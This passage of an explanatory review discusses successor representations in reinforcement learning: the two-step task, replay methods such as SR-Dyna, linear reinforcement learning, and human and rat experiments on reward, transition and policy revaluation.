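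An agent that passes a reward revaluation test can't be relying on a simple store of cached values, but it could be using either the successor representation or a one-step model. The *two-step task*, the most popular human test of planning, can't distinguish between these two explanations either. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced it in 2011 to measure model-based and model-free choice trial by trial, instead of with a single choice at the end of training.

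On each trial, a person picks one of two symbols. The left symbol leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the reverse. On the coloured screen, the person chooses between two pictures, each of which may pay money. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) describes, the chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

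Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the person picks the left symbol, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the win and tends to pick left again. A model-based learner raises its value for the blue screen and tends to switch to the right symbol, because that symbol usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure how often people repeat their first choice after wins and losses, and whether this differs between common and rare transitions.

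A learner with a successor representation also switches. Ignoring discounting, its row for the left symbol has 0.7 for pink and 0.3 for blue, and its row for the right symbol has the reverse. If both screens were worth 0.5 before the win and blue is worth 0.6 after it, left is worth 0.53 and right 0.57. The model-based learner multiplies the same numbers. The links between symbols and screens stay the same, so each win or loss is a small reward revaluation.

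*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (2020) reports a simulation in which a successor representation produced the same pattern of repeated choices as a model-based learner. Russek and colleagues point out that the studies linking model-based choice to dopamine and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, all used reward revaluation in very shallow tasks. A successor representation is therefore enough to explain the behaviour in those studies.

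A model-based learner values a screen by the better of its two pictures, while the successor representation uses an average of the two, weighted by how often the person has picked each. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (Kahn and Daw, 2025) introduces a version of the task that uses this difference. People sail to one of two islands and then choose one of two merchant boats there. Between these trips, a random boat comes to them, so they learn what it pays without choosing it.

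Suppose someone has always picked the first boat on an island, and then its chance of paying drops from 85% to 15% while the second boat's rises from 15% to 85%. Once the person has learned this from the visiting boats, a model-based learner still values the island at 0.85. A learner with a successor representation values it at 0.15, because its table still predicts that the person will pick the first boat. This kind of change is called policy revaluation, and it happens many times in one session.

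### Other habits that look like planning

The two-step task has alternatives to planning other than the successor representation. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) observed that planning offers little advantage in the original version. In their simulations, a simple model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials, a model-based one on 55.7%, and random choice on 50%. They then simplified the task to make planning more useful. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, each second-stage screen offered only one action, and the two screens gave rewards with probabilities of 80% and 20%, which swapped every 50 trials. The model-based learner then won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%.

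This change also made planning easier to imitate. One of their simulated learners uses the last outcome, a win or a loss on either screen, as one of four cues, and learns by trial and error which symbol is most often rewarded after each. It ends up with a fixed rule, such as picking the left symbol after a win on the pink screen and the right symbol after a loss there. This rule makes it look model-based in the standard analysis, although it never plans ahead. Looking at several trials distinguishes it from a model-based learner, because only the most recent trial affects its choice, whereas the influence of past trials on a model-based learner fades gradually.

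Another learner in the same paper estimates which screen currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each case. It won about as often as the model-based learner, and its choices looked almost the same. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people typically do about 200 trials. Akam and colleagues thought such habits were unlikely to explain most of the human results, since people do few trials and hear in advance how the task works. Animals that train for much longer have more opportunity to learn such habits.

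One proposed remedy was to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that the left symbol starts to lead mostly to the blue screen and a fixed rule linking the last win to the next choice stops working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the task with such reversals. They would not distinguish a successor representation from a model-based learner, though. Every trial begins with the choice of a symbol, so the learner experiences the new link from the start and directly corrects that symbol's row in the representation. With one action per screen, that row is essentially a list of transition probabilities, and a model-based learner would update the same numbers.

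*Reward Bases* (2024) describes another model-free way to adapt to reward devaluation. Its model learns a separate cached value for each type of reward and weights each value by how much the animal currently wants that reward. If a rat has had enough pellets but still wants sugar water, it can lower the weight on pellets and change its preferences immediately, without predicting any states. In a simulated room with three types of object, this model did as well as a successor representation when the wanted object changed, and it used much less computation. It can be seen as a compressed successor representation that keeps only the distinctions between types of reward. It would not help with the pellets in A, where one box gets worse but the animal wants pellets as much as before.

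### Is the table a model?

Researchers also disagree about what to call M. *Reward Bases* describes the successor representation as a model-free method, which fits the TD rule the agent usually uses to learn it. The agent also makes the same mistakes as a learner that caches, because after the doors swap it has to travel from S again before it can choose correctly.

Kahn and Daw call the successor representation a multi-step world model and classify it as a planning algorithm. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* more cautiously describes it as a "precompiled" representation of the model under a given policy. The argument for calling it a model is that its table contains predictions about states instead of rewards.

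The mathematics gives this side a stronger argument than the names do. Since M = (I − γT)⁻¹, rearranging gives

T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

so a correct table contains every one-step transition probability under the policy. An agent could recover them by inverting its table. The rat doesn't do this when it chooses, and what it would recover is limited to its own habits, without the unused door from Y to B.

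The recovered model also stops making sense after a local change. Once the rat has learned about the swapped doors, its table has corrected rows for X and Y but an outdated row for S. Inverting this table gives probabilities of 1 for going from S to X, 0.9 for going straight to A, and −0.9 for going straight to C, which no maze can have. A partly outdated one-step model still describes a possible maze, and the agent can plan in it. A partly outdated M may not, because its rows have to agree with one another.

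How the agent learned the table doesn't settle whether it is model-based or model-free either. If the rat had computed M from T instead, it would have the same table and, without recomputing it, would make the same first choice after any of the three changes. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017) describes an intermediate family of algorithms that store partially computed values. Akam and colleagues likewise suggest that model-based and model-free learning are better thought of as a spectrum, though they reserve "model-based" for agents that predict the next state from a chosen action.

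An agent usually learns the successor representation in a model-free way, but the resulting table can fairly be called a model of one policy. For predicting behaviour, it is more useful to ask which questions the agent can answer from what it has stored, as Carvalho and colleagues do for predictive representations in general. From M, the rat can work out the value of going left for any amounts of food in the boxes, as long as it keeps its usual route and the doors stay where they were, but it cannot work out what going right would be worth if it took a different door in Y.

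## Ways to recover the missing flexibility

A rat that relies on its stored table M chooses badly when a distant link changes or a new reward makes its old habits a mistake. Researchers have proposed several repairs, which differ mainly in whether the agent does the extra work at the moment of choice, between choices, or once in advance.

### Recomputing the table at the moment of choice

One solution is to recompute M before every choice instead of storing it. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent, SR-MB, that learns where each action leads and, separately, how often it takes each action. From these it works out T, the one-step transition probabilities under its current policy, and then computes M from T. It can invert the matrix I − γT to get every row at once, or sum the series I + γT + γ²T² + … for only the row it needs. A recurrent neural network could compute this sum by letting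 activity spread from the current state along its connections.

In the rat's maze the sum has only three terms, because every run ends after two steps. Suppose the experimenter swaps the doors again, so that X leads to C and Y's usual door leads to A, and the rat learns this in X and Y. Only those two rows of T change, but the rat uses the new row for X when it computes the row for L, so the 0.81 moves from column A to column C. L is now worth 3.24 and R is worth 8.1, and the rat goes right on its first run. Recomputing the rows also worked on Russek and colleagues' grid. After the agent had met the new wall from the adjacent square, its recomputed rows no longer predicted visits to the far side, and its values led it straight to the shortest remaining route.

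This is slow because each extra term takes another multiplication by T. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Russek and colleagues used, the weight on a future step doesn't fall below 1% until 90 steps ahead, so the agent loses much of the speed that made M attractive.

SR-MB still fails policy revaluation. If the experimenter puts 20 pellets in B, the rat still computes T from its past choices, and in Y it has been choosing C. After each choice, Russek and colleagues' agent moved its estimate of its own action probabilities a tenth of the way towards the action it had just taken. With that update, if the rat starts with even odds for the two doors in Y, three runs through the door to C lower the probability of the door to B to 0.36, below the 0.375 needed for going right to look better than going left.

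### Why the best action has to wait for the rewards

It might seem that the rat could avoid this by computing M for the best policy instead of its usual one. The trouble is that the best policy depends on the rewards. Under a fixed policy, the values are

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …

and the rewards stand at the right-hand end of every term. The agent can do all the multiplication by T first and bring in R at the end. For the best policy, the value of a state is

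V*(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the maximum is over actions a. The agent can't pick the maximum until it has added up the rewards behind each action.

No single row for room Y gives its best value for every combination of rewards. That value is 0.9 times the larger of the rewards in B and C. If C holds 4 pellets and B is empty, the value is 3.6, so the row must have 0.9 under C. If B holds 4 pellets and C is empty, the row must have 0.9 under B. But if both boxes hold 4 pellets, that row gives 7.2, when the correct value is still 3.6 because the rat can go through only one door.

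Russek and colleagues also had an anatomical reason for ruling out the maximum. They supposed that the cortex predicts states without access to rewards, then passes its predictions to the striatum, which holds what the animal has learned about rewards. A computer program doesn't have this constraint. It can compute M, use the rewards to find a better policy, recompute M for the new policy, and repeat until nothing changes, a method called policy iteration. In the maze, one round is enough. The rat compares 18 with 3.6 in Y, switches to the door to B, and recomputes R as 16.2. In a larger task the program may need many rounds, each with a new M, so it does about as much work as a model-based learner.

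### Replaying old experience between choices

An agent can instead do the extra work between choices. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, published in 1991, the agent learns from real steps and then learns again from remembered or simulated ones. The common version, Dyna-Q, updates cached action values by replaying steps. Suppose A drops from 10 pellets to 1 and the rat discovers this in the box. Replaying the step from X to A lowers the value of X's door towards 0.9, and then replaying the step from S to X lowers the value of L towards 0.81. If the order were reversed, replaying the step from S to X would change nothing. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, describe this as a model-based system training a model-free one. They found signs of such training in people's ratings of shapes that had no bearing on reward.

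Russek and colleagues' version, SR-Dyna, replays steps into H, the table of expected visits to pairs of a state and an action. It stores each step as a state, an action and a next state. For each replayed step it makes the change

H(sa, ·) ← H(sa, ·) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′a*, ·) − H(sa, ·)]

where a* is the action in s′ that has the highest value under the present reward weights. Ordinary learning of H uses whichever action the agent actually took next. With a*, the agent relearns its expected visits as if it will act sensibly from s′ onwards, given what it now knows about rewards. Russek and colleagues allowed the maximum here because they assumed that, during rest, the cortex and the striatum can work through a memory one after the other.

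Suppose the rat has tried the door from Y to B before, so after finding 20 pellets in B it correctly prefers that door when in Y. If it then replays the step from S to Y once, with a learning rate of 0.5, the row for R moves halfway towards the route through B. The entry for B rises from 0 to 0.405 and the entry for C falls from 0.81 to 0.405. R is now worth 9.72, so the rat goes right.

On a larger map the correction has to travel back one state at a time, and Russek and colleagues' agent, SR-Dyna, replayed its memories in random order. After each change it replayed 10,000 memories, about 25 for each of the 400 combinations of square and move. It then solved the latent-learning, detour and policy revaluation tasks, as did Dyna-Q. With only 10 replayed memories, SR-Dyna still solved the latent-learning task but failed the other two, and Dyna-Q failed all three. The main simulations compared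 only these two amounts, so an agent may need far fewer than 10,000. Russek and colleagues expected that replaying the most useful memories first would reduce the number needed.

When only a reward changes, SR-Dyna can use its stored rows, whereas Dyna-Q has to use replay to propagate the change back to the start. An experiment could therefore disrupt replay and test whether reward revaluation survives. Slower learning would not distinguish the two methods, because both learned a route more slowly without replay in the simulations.

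Each replayed step in SR-Dyna corrects a row of 400 numbers, so 10,000 replays make four million corrections, compared with 10,000 in Dyna-Q. The agent also needs free time for replay between the change and the choice. Replaying outdated memories can restore links that no longer exist. After the doors swap, the rat still has memories of going from X to A. Russek and colleagues' agent reduced this problem by favouring recent memories of each action.

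### Keeping a table for a random policy

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep M from becoming specialised to the agent's habits. The agent stores M for a policy that picks among the available actions at random, and keeps using it even when its own behaviour changes. For the rat, the row for R then has 0.405 in the columns for both B and C, which is why a rat that had wandered at random valued R at 9.72 and chose correctly when B held 20 pellets.

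With 12 pellets in B, the same table gives R a value of 0.405 × 16 = 6.48, so the rat goes left and gets 10 pellets when it could have had 12. The table includes an even chance that the rat will take the wrong door in Y, although it would never do so if it got there. The rat makes the wrong choice whenever B holds between 10 and 16 pellets. The problem gets worse with depth, because a reward behind seven two-way choices in a row counts for 1/128 of its discounted value.

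Whether this agent passes a policy revaluation test therefore depends on the amounts the experimenter picks. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) point out that it passes the standard version, which researchers designed to defeat a table based on the agent's own habits, but that it is easy to construct a similar task that defeats a table based on any fixed policy, including the random one.

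In Musial and colleagues' simulations, an agent could learn such a table from the four opening trials, which forced it down each path once. An agent with a smaller table that had columns for only four possible reward sites also passed policy revaluation and failed transition revaluation. The human participants showed the same pattern.

Work on computer benchmarks suggests that random-policy values are more useful than they appear in the maze. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) studies a set of benchmark tasks called BRIDGE. In many of them, the action with the highest value under random play is also the best action. The paper analyses a simple algorithm that relies on this. At each point, the algorithm tries every action, follows each one with many stretches of random play, and keeps the action that scored best.

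*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to versions of these tasks with "sticky" actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the last action instead of the new one. Acting on the random policy's values approximately solved more than half of them. Many more could be solved if the agent first applied a few steps of value iteration, which replaces the average over the next actions with the best of them. One such step would also correct the rat's values when B holds 12 pellets. It would value Y by its better door, at 10.8, and R at 9.72. But the rat has to know that R leads to Y to take that step, so it needs part of a one-step model.

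None of this helps when links change, because a random-policy table goes out of date like any other.

### Linear reinforcement learning

Piray and Daw took a different approach, based on work in control engineering by Emanuel Todorov. They changed the agent's goal slightly, so that the maximum disappears from the equations. The agent has a *default policy*, π_d, which in most of their simulations chose evenly among the possible moves. The agent can depart from the default, but it pays for doing so. At each step it receives

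r(s) − λ KL(π ‖ π_d), where KL(π ‖ π_d) = Σ π(a | s) log[π(a | s) / π_d(a | s)]

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if the agent keeps to the default and grows as the agent moves away from it. The number λ sets how many units of reward a departure costs. With this penalty, the best possible value of a state is

v(s) = r(s) + λ log Σ π_d(a | s) exp(v(s_a) / λ)

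where s_a is the state that action a leads to. The sum is an ordinary average over the default policy. But because the agent takes the exponential of each value first, the largest value dominates the average.

Room Y again has 12 pellets in B and 4 in C, and this example leaves out discounting and step costs. The true best value is 12 and the plain average is 8. With λ = 1, the formula gives log(½e¹² + ½e⁴) = 11.31. The left-hand room, X, is worth 10, so the rat now prefers the right, whereas it went left using the random-policy table. Its choices are still partly random, so it goes right 79% of the time. With λ = 10, Y is worth only 8.78 and the rat goes right 47% of the time. A larger λ therefore moves the method from choosing the best door towards averaging over both.

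If z(s) stands for exp(v(s)/λ), the equation for v becomes a set of linear equations in z, which have a direct solution:

exp(v / λ) = D T_G exp(r_G / λ), with D = (diag(exp(−r_N / λ)) − T_N)⁻¹

T_N contains the probabilities of moving between ordinary states under the default policy, and T_G contains the probabilities of moving from ordinary states to goals. The vectors r_N and r_G hold the rewards in ordinary states and goals, and "diag" puts a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. Piray and Daw call D the *default representation*. The goals' rewards appear only at the end of the formula, so the agent can change them and compute new values without changing D. This lets it pass reward revaluation tests, and usually policy revaluation tests too.

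If every ordinary step costs the same amount c, D is the successor representation M of the default policy, multiplied by a constant, with exp(−c/λ) in place of γ. Most of the extra flexibility comes from what the agent multiplies the table by. The two tables differ more when costs vary. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) compared them on grids where most steps cost 1 and some squares cost 20. M reflects how many steps apart two places are, while D also reflects the expensive squares between them.

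Tse and colleagues showed that an agent can learn D with a TD rule like the one for M, as long as it follows the default policy or corrects for the difference. But it also needs T_G to use D. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) describes how to learn the product of D and T_G directly, which removes this need. After a step from s to s′, the agent moves the row for s towards exp(r/λ) times the row for s′, where the row for a goal has a 1 in its own column. The table has one row per ordinary state and one column per goal, so the rat would need 9 numbers instead of 36. Without step costs, each entry is the chance of ending up in that column's goal box under the default policy.

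### What linear reinforcement learning assumes

The linear solution works only if goals are states where an episode ends. Changing the reward of an ordinary state, such as by adding pellets to a room the rat walks through, changes D. An agent visiting several goals in a row must treat each as the end of a separate episode or build some of them into D.

Linear reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent can control where it goes. In an example from Piray and Daw, both actions available in one state lead to +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the state is worth 0 on average. Because the method treats the outcome as under the agent's control, it gives the state a value of about 9.3 when λ = 1, and the agent would turn down a certain 5 elsewhere to go there. For tasks with chance transitions, Piray and Daw had the agent first solve the problem as if it had full control and then choose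 the actions that came closest to that solution. This was good enough for the two-step task.

The default policy also leaves a bias. When one reward is much larger than the others, the formula subtracts about λ log(1/p) from its value if the agent reaches it through an action with default probability p. If the rat's default policy in Y chose the door to B only 5% of the time, the formula would subtract 3 pellets with λ = 1. The rat would still go right for 20 pellets in B, which a rat with an ordinary M and the same habits would not do, but it would lean left for 12. Piray and Daw trained a default policy for 1,000 episodes to reach one spot in a four-room maze. The training helped when the goal moved within the same room and hurt when it moved to another room, because the agent kept entering the old room.

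Making λ very small would remove most of this bias, but it would also make some numbers in the equation extremely large. With λ = 0.1, a box of 12 pellets enters the equation as e¹²⁰, a number with 53 digits. Piray and Daw had to raise λ to 10 in one of their simulations to avoid overflow, and they suggest that brains face a similar limit on precision. With moderate settings, linear reinforcement learning came close to the lowest possible cost on a seven-level decision tree with random costs.

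### New goals and barriers

A new goal in an ordinary state is more work than a new reward in an old goal, because the state now has to end the episode. That changes one row of the matrix that D inverts. The agent does not need to invert the whole matrix again, because a formula known as the Woodbury identity gives the new table from the old one:

D_new = D − (m d D) / (1 + d m)

Here m is the column of the old D for the new goal, and d is the row of changes. For a maze with 100 squares, this takes on the order of 10,000 operations, while a full inversion takes on the order of a million. Piray and Daw computed D once for a 10 × 10 maze with 20 blocked squares and used these corrections to plan between every pair of open squares. The paths matched the shortest paths that an exhaustive search found.

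The same formula handles a wall, with a correction for each state whose moves have changed. In the rat's maze, the swapped doors lead directly into goals, so the rat only has to replace the entries in T_G, not correct D. A rat that stored only the product of D and T_G would lose this advantage, because its row for S would still reflect the old doors.

Piray and Daw note that the same algebra can repair an ordinary M after a wall goes up, but they argue that this isn't enough, because the policy behind M will be wrong for the new layout. This seems to conflict with Russek and colleagues' result, since an M repaired in this way is the same as one recomputed from T, and their recomputing agent did find the detour. That agent probably succeeded because its policy was still partly random. It had made only five runs to the reward after its random exploration. Each choice moved the policy a tenth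 of the way towards that choice, so five repetitions left 59% of the old probabilities in place. An agent with much more practice on the blocked route would keep less of its random policy and might well fail to find the detour.

### The methods against the three tests

The table applies when the agent has learned about each change only where it happened, and the detour or door swap is more than one step from the choice.

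| Method | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Fails | Fails | Fails | Needs fresh runs from the start |
| Dyna-Q, much replay | Passes | Passes | Passes | Time between choices |
| Dyna-Q, little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails | Little |
| M learned by TD | Passes | Fails | Fails | Storage of S² numbers |
| M recomputed from T | Passes | Passes, if habits are not too fixed | Fails | Computation at each choice |
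| SR-Dyna, much replay | Passes | Passes | Passes | Time between choices, and a large table |
| SR-Dyna, little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails | A large table |
| M for a random policy | Usually passes | Fails | Depends on the amounts | Poor estimates when many choices lie ahead |
| Linear reinforcement learning | Passes, for rewards in goals | Passes after a correction | Passes, unless λ is large or the default is strongly biased | Bias towards the default, and errors when outcomes depend on chance |
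| Full search with a one-step model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Computation that grows quickly with depth |

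## Evidence from people, animals and the brain

If people rely on a successor representation learned from their own behaviour, they should adapt easily when a distant reward changes, but fail to adapt when a distant link changes or a new reward appears somewhere they rarely go. Experiments have confirmed that people adapt easily to changed rewards. The evidence for the two predicted failures is less consistent. One study found both, but only in part, and another found only the failure to adapt to changed links.

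### The 2017 experiments

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested these predictions in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first experiment, 58 people watched two sequences of three pictures, one followed by a large reward and the other by a small one. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards. In the reward condition, the two rewards had been swapped, while in the transition condition the two final pictures had been swapped, so each middle picture now led to the other ending. In both conditions, the better starting picture had become the worse one, but participants had not seen the starting pictures since the change.

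The participants then said which starting picture they preferred. A score of 0 meant no change in preference, and a score of 1 meant a complete reversal. The average score was 0.52 after the rewards changed, 0.45 after the links changed, and 0.03 in a control condition that gave people no reason to change their preference.

No standard learner produces these scores on its own. Cached values would give scores near zero in both conditions. A successor representation would score well after the rewards changed but near zero after the links changed, far below 0.45. A model-based learner would do equally well in both conditions. Mixing model-based learning with cached values would lower both scores without creating a gap between them. The observed gap was small but consistent from person to person.

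Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid, in which people combine a successor representation with some model-based computation. Both parts adjust to a new reward, but only the model-based part adjusts to a new link. After subtracting the control score, people's adjustment was 0.49 for new rewards and 0.42 for new links. If the two contributions add up, the successor representation accounts for only about a seventh of people's adjustment to new rewards.

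A purely model-based learner that learns links more slowly than rewards would also produce this gap. The second experiment addressed this by letting people choose their own path through the states and by adding a policy revaluation test. No links change in that test, so slow learning about links can't impair performance. The share of people who switched to the newly better choice was 0.66 after reward revaluation, 0.47 after transition revaluation, 0.50 after policy revaluation and 0.08 in the control condition.

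The drop from 0.66 to 0.50 is the study's strongest evidence for a successor representation, because a learner that was merely slow with links would have scored the same on both tests. But half the participants still passed policy revaluation, which a table built purely from habit would not allow. The hybrid therefore needs a model-based part that can also find a new best action, either by searching a one-step model or through enough replay into the table. Recomputing M from the one-step links wouldn't be enough, since it keeps the old policy.

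### A larger study with a different pattern

Musial and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a larger maze and 520 participants, and registered their predictions in advance. They were mainly interested in addiction, which some theories treat as a shift towards habit. A successor representation is a subtle kind of habit that the usual tests can't detect. Half the participants drank at a level that a standard questionnaire classes as high-risk. Half of each group searched a virtual apartment for cash, and the rest toured a virtual bar collecting glasses of their favourite drink. Musial and colleagues excluded 92 people who had not clearly learned the best path in every condition.

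The clearest results come from the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment. Compared with the control condition, they switched paths far more often when a distant reward changed but no more often when distant links changed. These results fit a successor representation better than the 2017 results did, because they show no sign of the model-based part of the hybrid.

But the same people did as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation. If they had relied on a table built from their own habits, they should have done worse on policy revaluation. Musial and colleagues checked whether people had taken the neglected path often enough to keep it in their tables. Participants had chosen it on only about 1% of learning trials, and those who chose it more often did no better on the test.

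The results for all 520 participants are less clear. Policy revaluation was again about as successful as reward revaluation, but participants also adapted somewhat to changed links. Compared with the control condition, the odds of switching were 16 times higher after links changed and 408 times higher after rewards changed.

Contrary to the hypothesis, high-risk drinkers showed no stronger signs of a successor representation than low-risk drinkers. Both groups adapted less well to new rewards in the bar than in the apartment, and seemed to rely more on cached values there. Musial and colleagues could largely rule out lower motivation or attention as the cause, because people learned the best paths equally well in both settings. They speculate that people who have often drunk in bars have learned not to trust their mental maps there, since alcohol impairs the hippocampus.

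### A random-policy table or a slow model

Musial and colleagues think people most likely used a table of the visits expected under random choice, possibly with columns only for the places where rewards tend to be, and also relied somewhat on cached values. As the previous section explained, such a table usually handles policy revaluation but not changed links. People could have learned it from the four opening trials, which forced them down each path once.

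This explanation was not among the registered predictions, and it depends on strong assumptions. After the four forced trials, people would have to leave the table unchanged for the next twenty, during which they nearly always took the best path. They would also have to learn the table from one trip down each path, which plain TD learning can't do because it carries predictions back only one state per trip. Musial and colleagues suggest that people might first learn a one-step model and convert it into a table, or use eligibility traces.

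A model-based learner that is slow to learn links, the alternative that Momennejad and colleagues tried to rule out, also predicts this pattern. Musial and colleagues fitted both this learner and the random-policy table with four reward sites to the low-risk drinkers' choices in the apartment. The table fitted slightly better, averaging 141 against 148 on a measure where lower is better, with standard errors of about 6 for each. In simulations with the fitted settings, the table also came closer to people's near-total failure when links changed.

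| Account or study | Distant reward changes | Distant links change | New reward on a neglected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table built from habits | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| Table for a random policy | Adapts | Fails | Usually adapts |
| Model-based, slow to learn links | Adapts | Adapts poorly | Adapts |
| Table built from habits plus model-based search | Adapts | Adapts in part | Adapts in part |
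| Second 2017 experiment, share switching | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Musial and colleagues, low-risk drinkers in the apartment | Adapted | No better than control | Adapted |

No single account in the table fits both studies. A successor table between the random and habitual ones would keep some weight on neglected paths, and the forced trials may have pushed the 2026 participants towards the random end. This would not explain why people in the 2017 study coped so much better with changed links. Musial and colleagues suggest that their larger maze made model-based search more demanding. Their participants also never saw that their old values had become wrong, because the test trials gave no feedback.

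Response times also count against the hybrid. If people turn to slow model-based computation when the successor representation goes wrong, they should take longest after a change of links. But Musial and colleagues found that people responded fastest after a change of links, averaging 552 milliseconds, compared with 599 after a change of reward and 616 in policy revaluation. They suggest that people using a successor representation might respond faster here because neither its stored rewards nor its rows for the early states have changed, so one option looks clearly better. However, someone who hadn't learned the new links would also respond quickly and get it wrong.

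Musial and colleagues propose giving people more trials with the new links before the test, since only a slow model-based learner would then improve.

### Old memories instead of a table

People may also adapt better to new rewards than to new links because they remember individual experiences. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, a simulated learner stores every moment as a separate memory and never overwrites it. Each memory contains a picture, its reward and a context, which is a fading record of earlier pictures. To estimate the value of a starting picture, the learner retrieves a memory that matches it, adds that memory's reward to a running total, updates its context and uses the new context to retrieve the next memory.

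The simulation reproduced the first 2017 experiment with 58 runs, one for each participant. It scored 0.52 for reward revaluation, the same as people, and 0.34 for transition revaluation, where people scored 0.45. Both scores are well below 1 because the learner sometimes retrieves an outdated memory.

Context makes this worse when links change. Suppose picture 1 used to lead to 3 and then to 5, and the experimenter shows that 3 now leads to 6. The memory of 5 has both 1 and 3 in its context, but the memory of 6 has only 3, because the new trials began at 3. When the learner imagines starting from 1, the context favours the old memory of 5. If only the rewards change, the old links are still correct, so favouring them does no harm.

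This account explains the gap in the first experiment without a stored table of expected visits. But the gap it produces is too large, at 0.18 compared with 0.07 in people. It resembles the successor representation in one respect, because a context that fades over several steps works much like an eligibility trace.

### What reaction times show about learning

Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, used reaction times to study how people learn such predictions, since people respond faster to a cue they expect. Choice experiments are poorly suited to this because they are short and each choice reveals little about what a person expects. Kahn and colleagues instead reanalysed data from a task without choices or rewards, in which people saw a sequence of 1,500 cues and responded to each by pressing one or two keys as fast as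 they could. The 15 possible cues were points in a hidden network, and the sequence was a random walk along its connections.

In one version, the network had three clusters, with many connections inside each and few between them. People respond more slowly when the walk crosses into a new cluster, even though that step is as likely as any other. Someone who had learned only one-step probabilities would not slow down. A successor representation predicts the new cluster less strongly because the walk rarely gets there over several steps, so the crossing is more surprising.

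Kahn and colleagues compared several ways of predicting people's reaction times, using data from 173 to 185 people per network. A successor representation updated after every cue did better than one-step probabilities updated in the same way. To the researchers' surprise, both did worse than a much simpler rule, which kept a running average of how often each cue had appeared recently, regardless of which cue came before it.

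Combining recency with a successor representation gave the best fit, about two units of log likelihood per person better than recency alone in every network. Each unit makes the data about 2.7 times as probable, so the gain was small but consistent. After crossing into a new cluster, people also responded about 3% faster to the second cue there than to the first, even after Kahn and colleagues controlled for recency. A successor representation predicts this because, once a person is in the new cluster, it assigns a high probability to the walk staying there.

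The fitted values of λ, which sets how long eligibility traces last, averaged 0.75, 0.64 and 0.79 in the three networks. A value of 0 would mean plain TD learning, and a value of 1 would mean that learning relies almost entirely on traces. The estimates ruled out both extremes but were closer to 1. Most theoretical work on the successor representation has assumed a value of 0.

Kahn and colleagues also looked for direct signs of each mechanism. Suppose cue S appears, then X, then T. With traces, the arrival of T immediately strengthens the prediction of T from S, two steps earlier. Plain TD learning would strengthen that prediction only after a later step from S to X. The next time S appeared, people responded to T about 30 milliseconds faster if they had recently seen this sequence than if they had seen T after other cues.

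A similar test for plain TD learning found a difference of only 3.5 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. That test needed longer sequences and had about 15,000 observations, compared with 94,000 for the traces, so it can't rule out an effect of similar size. Kahn and colleagues also tried recomputing the table from one-step links, but this didn't improve predictions of reaction times.

Traces would make Musial and colleagues' explanation more plausible, since they could build a rough table from a single trip down each path. But they don't help with changed links, for the reasons given earlier.

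### Rats that explored without a reward

A table based on actual behaviour should also depend on how an animal explored. As described earlier, Menezes and colleagues found that simulated agents learned fastest if their unrewarded trials had ended at the future goal, which was also true of Karn and Munn's rats. They also compared their agents with results from two other old studies.

One experiment used a water maze, in which rats swim until they find a hidden platform. Sutherland and Linggard first let some rats learn the platform's correct location and others a wrong location, while a third group swam in a different pool. Rats that had learned the correct location were later by far the fastest. Those that had learned the wrong one were slower at first than rats that didn't know the pool, but soon overtook them. The simulated agents showed a similar pattern when their input was images of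 the maze. A table that leads to the wrong place slows the agent at first, but it still records how the rest of the maze fits together.

The other study, by Daub, tested one-way doors that stop rats from turning back. Exploring a maze without doors helped rats that later learned it without doors. When the doors were in place during learning, rats that had explored did no better than rats that hadn't. In the simulation, the doors also greatly helped agents whether or not they had explored, but those that hadn't still took longer to catch up. Without doors, neither group of agents mastered the maze within the time limit.

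Menezes and colleagues then simulated a condition that Daub never tried, in which the maze had doors during exploration but not during learning. The agent with a successor representation mastered the maze, while an agent that learned values by replaying its experience gained nothing from having explored with doors. An experiment with rats could test this prediction.

The comparison somewhat favours the successor representation, though, because the values learned during unrewarded exploration are all close to zero. An agent that relies on them would be unlikely to benefit from the way it explored. A comparison with an agent that searches a one-step model would be a harder test.

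### The dopamine puzzle

When a reward is better or worse than expected, dopamine neurons signal something close to the prediction error of TD learning, which made dopamine the natural basis for model-free learning. But studies have also linked dopamine to choices that look model-based. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* calls this "a great mystery" because the two kinds of learning have very different formulas but seem to depend on similar circuits connecting the cortex, the striatum and the dopamine system.

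Russek and colleagues proposed that the learning rule can stay the same if its input changes. On the usual view, the striatum receives a description of the present state from the cortex and stores a weight for each part of it, and dopamine prediction errors adjust these weights. If the description is only a label for the present state, the weights become cached values. If it is the state's row of the successor matrix M, they become estimates of the reward in each state. The brain would then need only one kind of reward learning for both habits and some of the behaviour that looks like planning.

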